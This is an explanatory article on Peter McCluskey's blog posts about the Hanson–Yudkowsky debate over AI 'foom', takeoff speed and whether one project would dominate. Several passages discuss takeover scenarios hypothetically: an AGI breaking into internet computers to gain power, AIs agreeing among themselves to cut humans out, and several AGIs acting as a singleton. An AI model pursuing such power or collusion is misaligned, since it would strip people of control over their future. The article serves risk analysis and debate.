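# Peter McCluskey on the Hanson–Yudkowsky AI foom debate

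## The 2008 debate and what McCluskey has written about it

The Hanson–Yudkowsky AI foom debate was about how artificial intelligence would come to exceed human ability, and particularly whether one AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, held the debate in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for at the time. Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, has returned to this question for more than a decade, mostly in book reviews.

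Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote posts, answered each other's, and argued with readers in the comments. The economist James Miller and the researcher Carl Shulman added guest posts. The blogger Scott Alexander, who was reading at the time, later put the audience in the thousands in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. According to the reference page on the debate at LessWrong, a forum for the same community, the two also argued about the need for a theory of "Friendliness" (roughly, how to give an AI goals that are good for people) and about the future of whole brain emulation, the copying of a human mind into software.

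### The terms

*Foom* is a very fast rise of one AI from modest ability to far above human ability, driven by *recursive self-improvement*, a process in which an AI improves the abilities that it uses to improve itself. For example, an AI that programs a little better than its makers might rewrite part of its own code, become a better programmer as a result, and then do the next rewrite better. This process isn't necessarily fast. If every improvement is harder to find than the one before, it may be very slow or stall, and an AI could go on improving itself for decades without foom.

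*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People call it fast or slow by its length, usually following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions in *Superintelligence* (2014), which an online reading group discussed in posts such as *Superintelligence 6*. Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. "Takeoff" is more neutral than "foom" because it leaves open how many AIs are involved and what drives them. Ten thousand competing firms could produce a takeoff, whereas a foom by definition involves only one system.

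*Locality* is the degree to which the gains from AI progress stay within one system or project instead of spreading through the economy. Luke Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016) reproduces a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) that describes the extreme case. A small team and its AI start with resources that are tiny on a global scale. They find one big innovation in AI software architecture and apply it to their own system. Together, the team and the improved AI then make further progress so quickly that outsiders cannot keep up. If this continued long enough, the result could be what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a single decision-making body with no rival in the world.

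### The two positions

Yudkowsky concluded that foom was likely. He expected that an AI would at some point become good enough at AI design to take over its own improvement, and would then go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in weeks or hours. A single system from a single project could gain the power to do what it wanted with the world. Its goals would therefore matter more than anything else about it, and its makers would have to get them right beforehand.

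Hanson concluded that AI would transform the world more or less as farming and industry had. In Alexander's summary of this view, many people invent and improve many technologies, and they build on one another's inventions, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. Hanson expected a new *growth mode*, his term for a long period of roughly steady exponential growth, and thought that *ems*, his word for whole brain emulations, might well cause it. But he expected the gains to spread among many firms and owners, with no single project taking over the rest.

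The debate was only partly about whether change would be fast or slow. In Hanson's economic modelling, an economy that can run human-level workers as software doubles in size in a matter of months, while the present world economy takes well over a decade. Alexander calls Hanson's view "gradual", but nobody living through such growth would find it gradual. Hanson denied that such growth would happen inside one machine.

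Two questions are in dispute. The first is how long AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it. The second is how concentrated the gains are, meaning how much of the world's capability ends up with the leader. These questions are separate, since growth could be rapid with thousands of participants or slow under one government monopoly.

The answers affect each other, though. If a project is six months ahead of its nearest rival and both double their ability every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If both double their ability every week, the same lead amounts to 26 doublings, a factor of about 67 million. This calculation assumes that the rival can't copy, buy or steal what the leader has, and much of the debate was about whether that is true.

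### The live debate and the ebook

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. Its focus on concentration of control separated their views better than a motion on speed alone would have, since Hanson could have conceded a lot about speed and still opposed it.

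By then the written exchange had become hard for newcomers to follow. In spring 2012 Muehlhauser, who ran the organization where Yudkowsky worked, asked the writer Kaj Sotala to summarize and analyze it. Sotala released a draft that November. The final version appeared in the ebook *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The organization, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the ebook under a Creative Commons licence, and LessWrong recommends it as the best starting point for most readers.

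The book opens with the 2008 posts, including the guest posts. After them come a transcript of the Jane Street debate, Sotala's summary, and a long technical report by Yudkowsky, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". In it, he recast his side of the argument as a question about returns on investment: if an AI puts mental work into improving its own mind, how much extra mental work does it get back? Hanson has no paper of comparable length in the book, so readers of the ebook get both men's cases as of 2008 but a much fuller later statement only from Yudkowsky, whose employer published it.

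Hanson returned to the subject in July 2014 with "I Still Don't Get Foom", a post responding to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. McCluskey was writing about the same book that month.

### McCluskey's posts

McCluskey subtitles his blog "Ramblings of a somewhat libertarian stock market speculator". Its sidebar lists 293 book reviews, 123 posts on artificial intelligence and 90 on investing. The titles in the *Archives of the Bayesian Investor Blog* go back to 2005 and show that he wrote about both debaters' subjects well before the debate. He wrote about futarchy, Hanson's proposal for government guided by prediction markets, in February 2005. *AI Risks* dates from September 2006 and *Steve Omohundro on AI Risks* from March 2008.

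McCluskey published no posts with titles about the debate in November or December 2008. His titles from those months are about automated market makers, Chinese stock risks, the Burning Man festival and other topics. Two conference reports are the most likely places to find a mention of the debate, but neither discusses it.

*Global Catastrophic Risks conference* (20 November 2008) is mostly about a proposed "Weather Machine", a layer of tiny steerable balloons that could regulate the climate or roast a city. McCluskey touches on the concentration of power, though only in governments, when he criticizes James Hughes, who had argued for world government and, in McCluskey's view, couldn't imagine power becoming too centralized. He found Bostrom's discussions of the subject much more thoughtful. *Convergence08*, posted nine days later, mentions Yudkowsky only for his advice that transhumanists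 worried about having few children should wait until they can code a child from scratch. The same report mentions political campaigns run by many copies of one person, which is close to Hanson's subject, but the idea came from a session led by Anders Sandberg.

A gap in McCluskey's blog is weak evidence about what he was reading or thinking. Much of the argument at Overcoming Bias took place in the comments, and he could have followed or joined it without posting on his own site.

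No title from 2013 refers to the ebook either. That August, in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), McCluskey reviewed a collection of academic papers on superhuman intelligence and used the word "foom". Discussing a chapter by James Miller, he remarked that small investors can very rarely tell apart "an AGI that goes foom and one that merely makes some people rich". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do about the full range of human mental work.) He didn't explain "foom", as if readers already knew it. He also gave the time that experiments take as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion lasting only days or weeks.

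Three posts followed in 2014. In February, McCluskey reviewed James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* in a post of the same name (2014), describing it as Yudkowsky's ideas in a slightly more organized but less rigorous form. He also thought Barrat showed too little curiosity about why so many people who claim expertise in AI disagree. On 28 July, he reviewed *Superintelligence* (2014), objecting to Bostrom's treatment of takeoff speed and promising a separate post "more about the general AI foom debate than about this book". Three days later he published *AGI Foom*, his first post with "foom" in its title.

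McCluskey also tied the two questions together in the *Superintelligence* review, writing that differences over takeoff speed were pretty much the only reason he and Bostrom disagreed about the likelihood of a winner-take-all outcome. On that account, someone who changed his mind about speed would also have changed much of his view on concentration. McCluskey evidently continued to regard the review as a reference point, because seven of his later posts link to it, from *AGI Foom* to *Deep Utopia* in 2024.

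In 2016 he wrote about Hanson's side of the debate, reviewing *The Age of Em* in May and then disputing parts of it in two shorter essays. *AGI Timelines* discusses Hanson's assumption that AGI other than ems will take a long time to develop. In *AI Phase Change?* McCluskey called the claim that AI progress had not been accelerating one of the book's weakest.

Since 2023 he has written about AI far more often, and new books and essays have led him to discuss Yudkowsky's arguments again. The latest post in the table, *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), responds to a proposal to slow AI down by international agreement. At least eight more posts have appeared since May 2026, when the archive list above was current, including *The AGI Chronicles* and *Obsolete*. None of the eight has "foom" in its title.

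The table gives the posts that bear most directly on the debate, along with the two conference reports from 2008.

| Date | Post | Connection with the debate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2008 | *Global Catastrophic Risks conference* | None, though written while the debate was going on |
| 29 November 2008 | *Convergence08* | A remark of Yudkowsky's on having children |
| 9 August 2013 | *Singularity Hypotheses* | Slow experiments as a limit on the speed of an intelligence explosion |
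| 13 February 2014 | *Our Final Invention* | Review of a popular account of Yudkowsky's ideas |
| 28 July 2014 | Review of *Superintelligence* | Takeoff speed and its link to a winner-take-all outcome |
| 31 July 2014 | *AGI Foom* | First title with the word "foom" |
| 24 May 2016 | *The Age of Em* | Review of Hanson's book on ems |
| 8 June 2016 | *AGI Timelines* | Hanson's assumption that AGI other than ems is far off |
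| 28 August 2016 | *AI Phase Change?* | Whether AI progress has accelerated |
| 30 January 2019 | *Drexler on AI Risk* | Links back to the *Superintelligence* review |
| 29 June 2023 | *Foom Liability* | Second title with the word "foom" |
| 25 April 2025 | *AI 2027 Thoughts* | Response to a forecast of very rapid AI progress |
| 6 September 2025 | *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* | Response to a statement from Yudkowsky's institute |
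| 26 September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It* | On the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares |
| 8 October 2025 | *IABIED: Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* | Further criticism of the same book |
| 9 July 2026 | *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* | How fast an economy with advanced AI could grow |
| 26 July 2026 | *Plan A, by AI-2040* | Whether a slowdown agreement would leave many comparable AIs or one leader |

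## How fast an AI could improve itself

Yudkowsky had three main reasons for expecting foom within weeks or hours. He argued that a modest change to the ape brain had produced an enormous change in ability, and that an AI redesigning itself would improve the very thing doing the redesigning, which neither evolution nor human engineering had done. He also saw no sign that the benefits of better thinking run out near the human level. McCluskey accepts that an AI could improve itself a great deal, but mostly disputes that it would happen within hours.

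### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky inferred from human evolution that ability needn't rise in proportion to the work that goes into a design. Humans have travelled to the Moon, which no chimpanzee could arrange, yet a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout. The two lineages split perhaps six or seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards.

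Yudkowsky later gave a more careful version in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection enlarges a brain only while the benefit of extra tissue outweighs the energy it uses. Hominid brains kept growing. In *New report*, his announcement of the paper, Yudkowsky reads this as evidence that the marginal return on brain size was increasing, presumably because improved wiring meant better algorithms, which made additional tissue more useful. If the same holds for AI, each advance in software also makes additional chips more useful.

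Culture is another possible explanation for the same growth. In April 2016 McCluskey reviewed Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), calling it by far the best book he had read on human evolution. He had previously wondered whether language depended on a lucky mutation. Henrich persuaded him that the causes of human uniqueness were in place two to three million years ago, and that language probably developed more gradually than many researchers think. Henrich also claims that, in an important sense, individual humans are no smarter than other apes, and that our advantage comes mostly from pooling what we know. He describes us as standing on "a very large pyramid of hobbits". McCluskey thought the evidence for this claim was weak, but found the idea plausible enough to be interesting.

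The review bears on Yudkowsky's premise, though it isn't about AI. If there is more and more worth learning from other people, a bigger brain becomes more useful even when its wiring stays the same. The rising returns would then come from the group's growing knowledge.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputes the comparison itself in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden jump in an AI's general ability, after which it no longer behaves well.) In his account, the animals of one generation together perform many billions of steps of learning, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and selection only slightly shifts the balance of traits in the next generation. Once humans could pass on what they had learned, most of it was no longer lost, so progress sped up enormously. AI developers don't start with that handicap,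 so they can't get the same jump by removing it.

Yudkowsky's side can answer that an AI would exploit culture far better than people do, because it could read everything on the internet and copy what it learned to other machines. Bostrom makes the point about reading, but a commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why an AI wouldn't have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Later developments support that objection, since language models learned from much of the web long before they could do a programmer's job. An AI gets much of the benefit of culture before it reaches human level, which leaves less room for rapid gains afterwards.

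### The closed loop

Natural selection worked on brains for hundreds of millions of years without becoming noticeably better at designing them. People then improved their tools, schools and laboratories, but still with the brains they had inherited. Recursive self-improvement would remove that limit. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that such a loop would either fizzle out, if one improvement failed to lead to another, or go foom. He thought a smooth course in between was unlikely because it would require diminishing returns of just the right strength.

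Most feedback loops in technology are very weak, however. Bostrom uses the word *crossover* for the point at which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work. *Superintelligence 6* shows how far an ordinary product is from that point. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. Hanson asked why the argument for an explosion wouldn't apply to other tools that help people build better tools, and pointed to Douglas Engelbart's ambitious plan for computer tools that would rapidly improve themselves. The best reply is that, unlike a search engine, an AI able to do all of a researcher's work is past crossover. But this doesn't explain what happens before crossover, when people still do most of the work.

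What happens after crossover depends on the returns. Bostrom writes the rate of change in intelligence as optimization power divided by *recalcitrance*, meaning the effort that goes into making a system smarter divided by how hard it is to make progress with that effort. A simpler equation, supplied here as an illustration and not taken from any of the participants, shows how much turns on this:

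dI/dt = c·I^k

Here I is the AI's ability, which starts at 1, and c, which sets the pace, is 0.1 a year. Suppose the AI does all the work and its effort is proportional to its ability. Then k = 1 means improvements are equally hard to find at every level of ability. They get harder to find as ability rises if k is below 1, and easier if k is above 1.

| Year | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
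| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | No finite value |

After ten years, the three cases in the table differ by less than a factor of two, so anyone with imprecise measurements would struggle to tell which case they were in. By year 19, one of them has reached 400. Nothing physical grows without limit, so k would eventually have to fall. The disagreement is about how far past human ability AI would be when that happens.

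Yudkowsky's choice between fizzling out and foom looks too stark under this equation, because any k between 0 and 1 gives growth that never stops or explodes. But his case for rapid improvement doesn't depend on k being above 1. With k = 1 and c = 10 a year, ability doubles about every 25 days and rises a thousandfold in under nine months. An opponent who proved that returns diminish slightly would still have to show that growth is slow.

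In a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel saw no likely obstacle to a rapid intelligence explosion. They argued that experiments can't be the bottleneck in research, because companies complain that researchers are scarce and expensive but not that nature is slow. McCluskey replied that complaining about nature does little to speed it up, and that a company may hire researchers partly for status. He also suggested that if speeding up experiments is as hard as adding intelligence, a sensible company would divide its money so that both limited its progress. He objected only to the shortest timetables, since he didn't think any of this would make it hard to achieve a thousandfold gain over a century.

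This is a good argument against a takeoff that depends on biology or factories. It is weaker where the experiments are computer programs, as they are in most AI research, because faster machines speed those up too. Yudkowsky has also long argued that a smarter mind needs fewer observations to reach the same conclusion. Still, to test a new design for itself, an AI may have to train the new version first, and a large training run takes weeks or months on many chips. Thinking faster doesn't shorten the run unless it leads to a more efficient way of training.

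There is also little evidence that more effort reliably brings faster progress. *Superintelligence 6* compares government funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, with several measures of the technology's progress, and finds surprisingly little relationship between them. This is only one example from a very different field, and the funding went to people whose abilities stayed the same.

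*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* questions how much room for improvement there is. It takes foom to mean a rise from one person's ability to a civilization's within days or hours, and argues from the efficiency of the human brain that this is possible but unlikely. If evolution has already brought the brain close to the limit of what a given amount of energy allows, an AI can't improve much by rewriting its software and has to wait for more hardware. Yudkowsky thinks the brain is nowhere near the limit, because neurons are extremely slow compared with transistors.

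### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson started from economic history. In his 2000 paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he fitted a small number of exponential growth modes to about two million years of estimates. The human economy doubled roughly every 230,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years or so under farming, and about every 15 years under industry. Growth sped up by a factor of about 250 with farming and about 60 with industry. Another speed-up in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

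Hanson doubted that a single machine could grow like this, because he thinks ability consists of many separate pieces of knowledge and specialized skills, most of which somebody has to acquire one at a time. A better method for one of them does little for the others. On this view, there is no master algorithm for an AI to find, and self-improvement looks like ordinary, laborious research.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that human brains stayed nearly the same throughout farming and industry, so we can learn little from that period's pattern about what happens when the brains themselves start to improve. He thought that past cases are a good guide when the new case has the same causes, and that this one doesn't. Two or three transitions are also too few to show that there is a rule.

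Hanson has a partial answer, because his series can be extended back before humans. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, so growth became about 150 times faster with human hunter-gatherers. In Hanson's series, the event that Yudkowsky treats as a warning of foom therefore looks like another speed-up of the usual size. But the series uses brain size before humans and economic output afterwards, so the match may be partly luck.

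### McCluskey's case for years

In a February 2014 review of Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, McCluskey called the idea that an AGI might become superintelligent in hours the book's weakest claim. He wrote that many people who had worked on AGI thought this too improbable to deserve much attention, citing Eric Baum's *What is Thought?* as an example, and that Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. He wanted some discussion of the more complex situation in which an AGI takes years to become superhuman. He also asked whether someone who puts the chance of the first AGI conquering the world at 1% should worry about it, a question Barrat had not addressed.

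Expert dismissal is only moderate evidence here, because the researchers may never have examined the argument. McCluskey partly anticipated this objection. In his experience, critics who ignore one step of Yudkowsky's reasoning have often considered and rejected another, so the step they ignore wouldn't change their conclusion. In *AGI Timelines* he added that the experts in Bostrom's survey expected superintelligence to come decades after human-level AI. He complained that Bostrom preferred a much faster scenario without explaining why his approach was less prone to bias.

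*AGI Foom* (2014) is McCluskey's attempt at something better. He begins by explaining that his experience with stock market models taught him to distrust tempting ones in which a single belief or number dominates the conclusion. He came to prefer being a "fox", a forecaster who requires several lines of reasoning to support a decision, to being a "hedgehog", who relies on one big idea. He therefore tried to use as many *reference classes* as possible. A reference class is a set of past cases that resemble the one in question, and forecasting from how those cases turned out is called taking the *outside view*.

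McCluskey first considers biological intelligence, where he looks at Hanson's growth modes. He notes that Hanson's footnotes extend the analysis back to the Cambrian explosion, more than 500 million years ago. McCluskey writes that the model implies a takeoff of a few years if an AGI takeoff causes the next transition to faster growth. The doubling times above give a similar answer. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or two and a half years if each doubling takes three months and about seven months if each takes three weeks. In Bostrom's terms, this is a moderate takeoff.

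Using many reference classes protects a forecaster from one bad analogy, but it doesn't help much if all the analogies share a flaw. Yudkowsky would say that these do, because unimproved human brains did the work in every case since farming began. McCluskey's best defence is that Yudkowsky's alternative is worse, because the forecast of hours or weeks depends on a chain of reasoning about a kind of system that nobody had built, plus one episode in evolution that took millions of years.

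The analogy with investing is also limited because an investor makes many bets and does well if his errors are small on average, while takeoff happens only once. Anyone preparing for it needs to know how likely a very fast takeoff is, as well as the best estimate of how long takeoff will last. Even if "a few years" is the right central estimate, the chance that takeoff lasts only weeks may be too large to ignore.

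### Whether progress was already speeding up

Hanson also expected human-level AI to take a long time, unless ems came first. In a 2012 blog post, which McCluskey quotes in *IABIED* (2025), Hanson reported asking a few researchers with twenty years in the field how far it had come in that time. They said 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the rest would take roughly another two to four centuries. In *The coming AI phase change* (2016), the futurist J. Storrs Hall contrasted this kind of estimate with formal polls of experts, whose median guess was in the 2040s.

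AGI could take a long time to arrive and still take off very fast once it does. But Hanson's reasons for expecting slow progress before human level overlap with his reasons for expecting gradual progress after it, because both depend on ability being made of many pieces. McCluskey examined these reasons in *AGI Timelines*. Hanson had used the median estimate across subfields of AI. McCluskey thought this was reasonable if the subfields are separate tasks that an AI has to master, such as vision and language. He thought it would fail if they are rival guesses about how to build intelligence, because a few good guesses will make the median one obsolete. He gave the example of genetic algorithms, which already looked fairly obsolete next to neural networks.

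McCluskey mostly agreed with Hanson's case against an intelligence explosion, but wanted to discourage strong confidence in it. He most doubted Hanson's argument that hardware gains had made software gains possible, which Hanson based on software having improved about as fast as hardware got cheaper. McCluskey pointed out that some third factor could have driven both, and put the chance that Hanson was right at under 50%. This matters for foom because an AI that can improve its software only as fast as new chips arrive can't improve itself rapidly just by thinking. Of Hanson's 14 other reasons, eight were about human intelligence. McCluskey thought most of the 14 were probably true but found their relevance hard to judge.

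He also thought ems would speed the arrival of other AGI. He guessed that smarter ems could more than double the rate of AI progress, citing economist Garett Jones's estimate that 40 extra IQ points raise a country's productivity by 50%. He gave Hanson "maybe a 15% chance" of being basically right about the timing of non-em AI, given Hanson's assumptions about ems. Hanson could reply that differences in IQ and output between countries don't isolate the effect of making researchers smarter, and the step from a country's output to AI research is McCluskey's own guess.

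*AI Phase Change?* tests the claim that AI progress hadn't accelerated. Hall hypothesized that progress had sped up about a decade earlier, when research moved from universities to industry, where people have more incentive to work on questions that matter. McCluskey thought something important had quite likely happened, including faster growth in AI's effects on people. He was less sure that AI was approaching human intelligence any faster.

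To check, he looked for other industries with a similar shift. Solar power showed only weak signs of a change around 2007. Hypertext, the linked text that the web is built on, was more informative. Its adoption in the early 1990s was "nearly foom-like", because developers could give away a small amount of code over the internet and no longer needed a big company to pay for hardware and marketing. But the software itself had hardly become more powerful, apart from the effects of having more users. McCluskey counted this as weak evidence against accelerating progress toward human-level AI. A commenter replied that those network effects had been astronomical, and that AI might benefit from something similar.

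McCluskey's point about subfields held up better than his doubts about acceleration. He later noted in *IABIED* that Hanson had published his estimate just as neural-network researchers, who mostly went to a different conference, were noticing an important acceleration. He expects that the research Hanson was extrapolating from would have taken at least a century to reach human level.

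## Whether one project would pull ahead of the rest

A fast takeoff need not have a single winner. Hanson's em economy would double every month or faster with thousands of firms taking part, and no firm would need to own much of it.

Slow self-improvement can also end with one winner. *Why AI may not foom* considers an AGI that improves smoothly and is as good at AI research as all the world's AI researchers combined. At their rate of progress, it would need decades to double its intelligence. It might still monopolize many industries, or break into many of the computers on the internet, and then use the extra computing power to become superintelligent. Yudkowsky similarly argued in 2008 that an AI that takes over poorly defended computers can keep its rivals off them, whereas any number of people can use a good design.

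### Hanson's case that innovations leak

Hanson began the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the main improvements to itself, use each better tool to make the next, and emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

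The closest real case Hanson knew was Engelbart's 1962 plan. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals, but these tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

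He then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others, and Hanson and Yudkowsky extended the list in the comments. The gap widens if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It narrows if competitors can find out what the leader is doing, especially if they share standards that make copying easy, or if they need one another's products. For example, an AI project that buys its chips and electricity has to share some of its gains with the suppliers. Hanson found the historical trend encouraging. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every rival form, but success in farming and industry was much less lopsided, and he attributed the change mainly to information leaking more.

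Yudkowsky accepted every item on Hanson's original list. He added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next step. He thought recursivity and the way early wins compound explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't.

By 7 December Hanson had concluded that he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about locality. He distinguished AI's *architecture*, its most important and least modular features, from its *content*, the small modular features it accumulates. If most progress comes from content, and developers follow common standards, each can use much of what the others produce and nobody gets far ahead. To get far ahead, a project would need a series of architectural insights, each powerful enough to lead to the next. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which Hanson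 thought was nowhere near enough. He saw no sign of such a series in AI research, where people kept rearranging a few old architectural ideas.

*Foom & Doom 1* argues the opposite. It claims that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet discovered, with the human brain as proof that one can exist, and that its discovery will produce a sharp, localized takeoff. If this is right, Hanson studied the wrong kind of system when he examined existing AI research. The objection is serious because his own list allows for a large gap when quality depends on a few crucial choices. But a simple idea is also easy to steal, and if one departing employee could carry it to a rival, the leader would have to win before anyone left.

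How well leaks protect the other projects therefore depends on how fast rivals copy the leader compared with how fast AI improves. In the debate, Hanson guessed that an economy of ems would double every week to month. Suppose AI ability grows equally fast and rivals reproduce each of the leader's improvements three months later. The leader would then be ahead by a factor of 8 if ability doubles every month, and by a factor of about 8,000 if it doubles every week. Even at Hanson's own growth rates, leaks would do little to hold back a leader unless rivals could copy it within days or weeks.

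### Yudkowsky's case that improvements stay put

Yudkowsky thought little would leak in a usable form. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time will each form a concept of it and build further ideas on that concept. Even if they run the same source code, their thoughts are then effectively in different languages, and different architectures make translation harder still. He pointed out that programmers writing a chess program in 2008 could get databases of past games but couldn't buy ready-made learned knowledge, so their programs had to do the learning themselves. He expected the same barrier to apply to improvements in an AI's code, since an AI can modify itself far more easily than it can adapt the modification for an AI that works differently.

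He allowed that very sophisticated AIs might overcome this barrier if they understood an improvement well enough to re-engineer it for another design. But an AI with that much understanding could already do AI theory, and he expected foom to have started by then.

Hanson replied that new technologies usually appear in many styles and then converge, as cars did after some early ones ran on steam. Companies that sell software have a reason to make their systems compatible, which academic researchers mostly lack. He also thought that an AI would need a lot of content, which newcomers starting from scratch could rarely match.

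Convergence turned out to be the main weakness in Yudkowsky's argument. The leading language models of the 2020s are mostly variants of one architecture, the transformer, and a company can train its model on text generated by a rival's model. Yudkowsky was partly right about content, because developers usually train a new model largely on raw data instead of buying pieces of someone else's model. But rivals could hire the engineers who made an improvement, or steal the whole program, without having to transplant the improvement from one AI into another. Researchers can now measure how far freely downloadable models trail the leading ones, which is a more direct test of leakage than anything available in 2008.

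Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether sharing among AIs would benefit humans. Yudkowsky compared humans in an economy of AIs to a country that can't adopt new technology, because biological brains are harder to upgrade than programs. He said it is much easier to argue that AIs won't pull ahead of one another than that they won't collectively pull ahead of us. They could then agree to cut us out. Hanson thought they would struggle to reach this agreement, since AIs would rely on property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and exterminating humans would threaten those institutions. This is reassuring only if the AIs can't change the rules for humans while keeping them for one another, as human governments have often done to powerless groups.

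### Several AGIs acting as one

In his July 2014 review of Bostrom's book, McCluskey wrote that "multiple independently designed AGIs" might form "a weakly coordinated singleton", and that he considered this more likely than Bostrom did.

A singleton can consist of several machines. Several projects might each build an AGI, with none able to defeat the others, and the AGIs might then agree on enough rules to act as a single power in some matters. For instance, they could jointly stop anyone else from building a competitor while still competing with one another for resources. Bostrom had asserted that if AGI arrived before ems, it would eliminate the risks that ems pose. McCluskey disagreed, because a weakly coordinated singleton could leave two of those risks unresolved: competition might drive out human traits, and many humans might not have enough resources to survive. He didn't explain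 how weak the coordination would be, but a singleton with firm control over its members could presumably prevent both, so "weakly" seems to mean that the members go on competing.

Neither debater expected McCluskey's scenario. Yudkowsky thought one AI's goals would decide the future, but in this scenario several AIs with different goals would have to bargain. Hanson expected many competitors with no single power above them. McCluskey's scenario includes such a power, and humans may have no part in it. Control of the world could end up in one place even if many projects shared the gains from AI progress.

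The scenario also affects which problems are worth working on. Bostrom seemed to doubt that we could do much about the risks from several superhuman AGIs, and McCluskey found this strange. He wanted people to study our ability to influence whether AGIs combine and how they treat lesser intelligences. He also asked what humans could do to bargain for "a habitable niche" in a world of many AGIs with unfriendly values. A commenter replied that Bostrom considers most of the book's problems relevant to a world of many AGIs too, so McCluskey may have overstated this difference.

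The scenario's main weakness is that it may not be stable. If the members can't restrain one another, one of them may improve faster than the rest, break the agreement and win outright, which is close to the outcome Yudkowsky feared. If they can, it's hard to see why their coordination would stay weak. An arrangement in between could last if the members remained roughly equal or depended on one another, but McCluskey mentions the idea only in passing and doesn't argue that they would. A takeoff lasting years, as he expected, would at least give them time to notice that one member was pulling ahead.

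### Whether outsiders would notice

Copying a leader or bargaining with it requires knowing that it has something unusual. McCluskey had questioned whether small investors would know this when he discussed James Miller's chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*. Miller described disturbing incentives that investors might create for a company developing AGI if the company was too large for any one investor to have much influence. McCluskey wasn't very concerned, because he doubted that small investors would be aware enough of the project to influence it. The company might keep the project quiet or be dishonest about it. Even accurate reports might not convince anyone, since they would sound much like reports of projects that had gone nowhere.

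McCluskey was writing about incentives, but his argument also implies that the stock market would give poor warning of a foom. A share price could rise because investors expected a profitable product, and the rise would look the same if the product was about to foom. Governments and anyone else who relied on company announcements would have the same problem. Rival engineers are better placed to notice because they know what to look for and can hire people away from the project, so a lot could leak among experts without small investors noticing.

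McCluskey wasn't confident that experts would notice either. Bostrom thought it wouldn't be too difficult to identify most of the capable people with a long-standing interest in AGI. McCluskey objected that Tim Berners-Lee had created a global hypertext system while the "leading" researchers in that field barely noticed him. If AGI needs only modest new insights, its inventor might be just as obscure, and the many people who wrongly believe they are making progress would make the competent ones harder to spot. Berners-Lee needed very little hardware, so this precedent has become less relevant now that developers train the leading models in enormous, expensive data centres that are difficult to hide.

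How much warning people get also matters for Hanson's practical advice. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, partly because we would know more about the problem later. Waiting is a bad plan unless that knowledge arrives gradually and in public, before any system is too far ahead for others to catch up.

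### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has proposed a way to get very capable AI without a single AI that could take over. He calls it Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). McCluskey reviewed Drexler's book-length paper on it in *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019). Developers would build broad AI systems out of many components, each with a narrow goal. Drexler's main example is Google's translation software, whose only goal is to translate the next piece of text, even if it needs to know a lot about the world to do so.

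Under Drexler's proposal, AI services would still help to develop better AI services, but no unified agent would improve itself. McCluskey describes this as removing the "self-" from recursive self-improvement, and compares it with Drexler's earlier change of mind about nanotechnology. Drexler first described machines that copy themselves. After people worried that such machines might multiply out of control, he recommended factories that could help to make better factories, although no single machine could copy itself. The proposal isn't an argument for a slow takeoff, since Drexler doesn't dispute that an intelligence explosion might come somewhat suddenly and fairly soon.

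McCluskey found the proposal more hopeful than Bostrom's book and more grounded in existing software practice. He also thought it would be easy to try and would create few risks. Drexler sees no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents, but McCluskey was more optimistic. He expected machine-learning developers to agree on how to classify the cases that matter, though he admitted that this gets complicated once software has to remember things.

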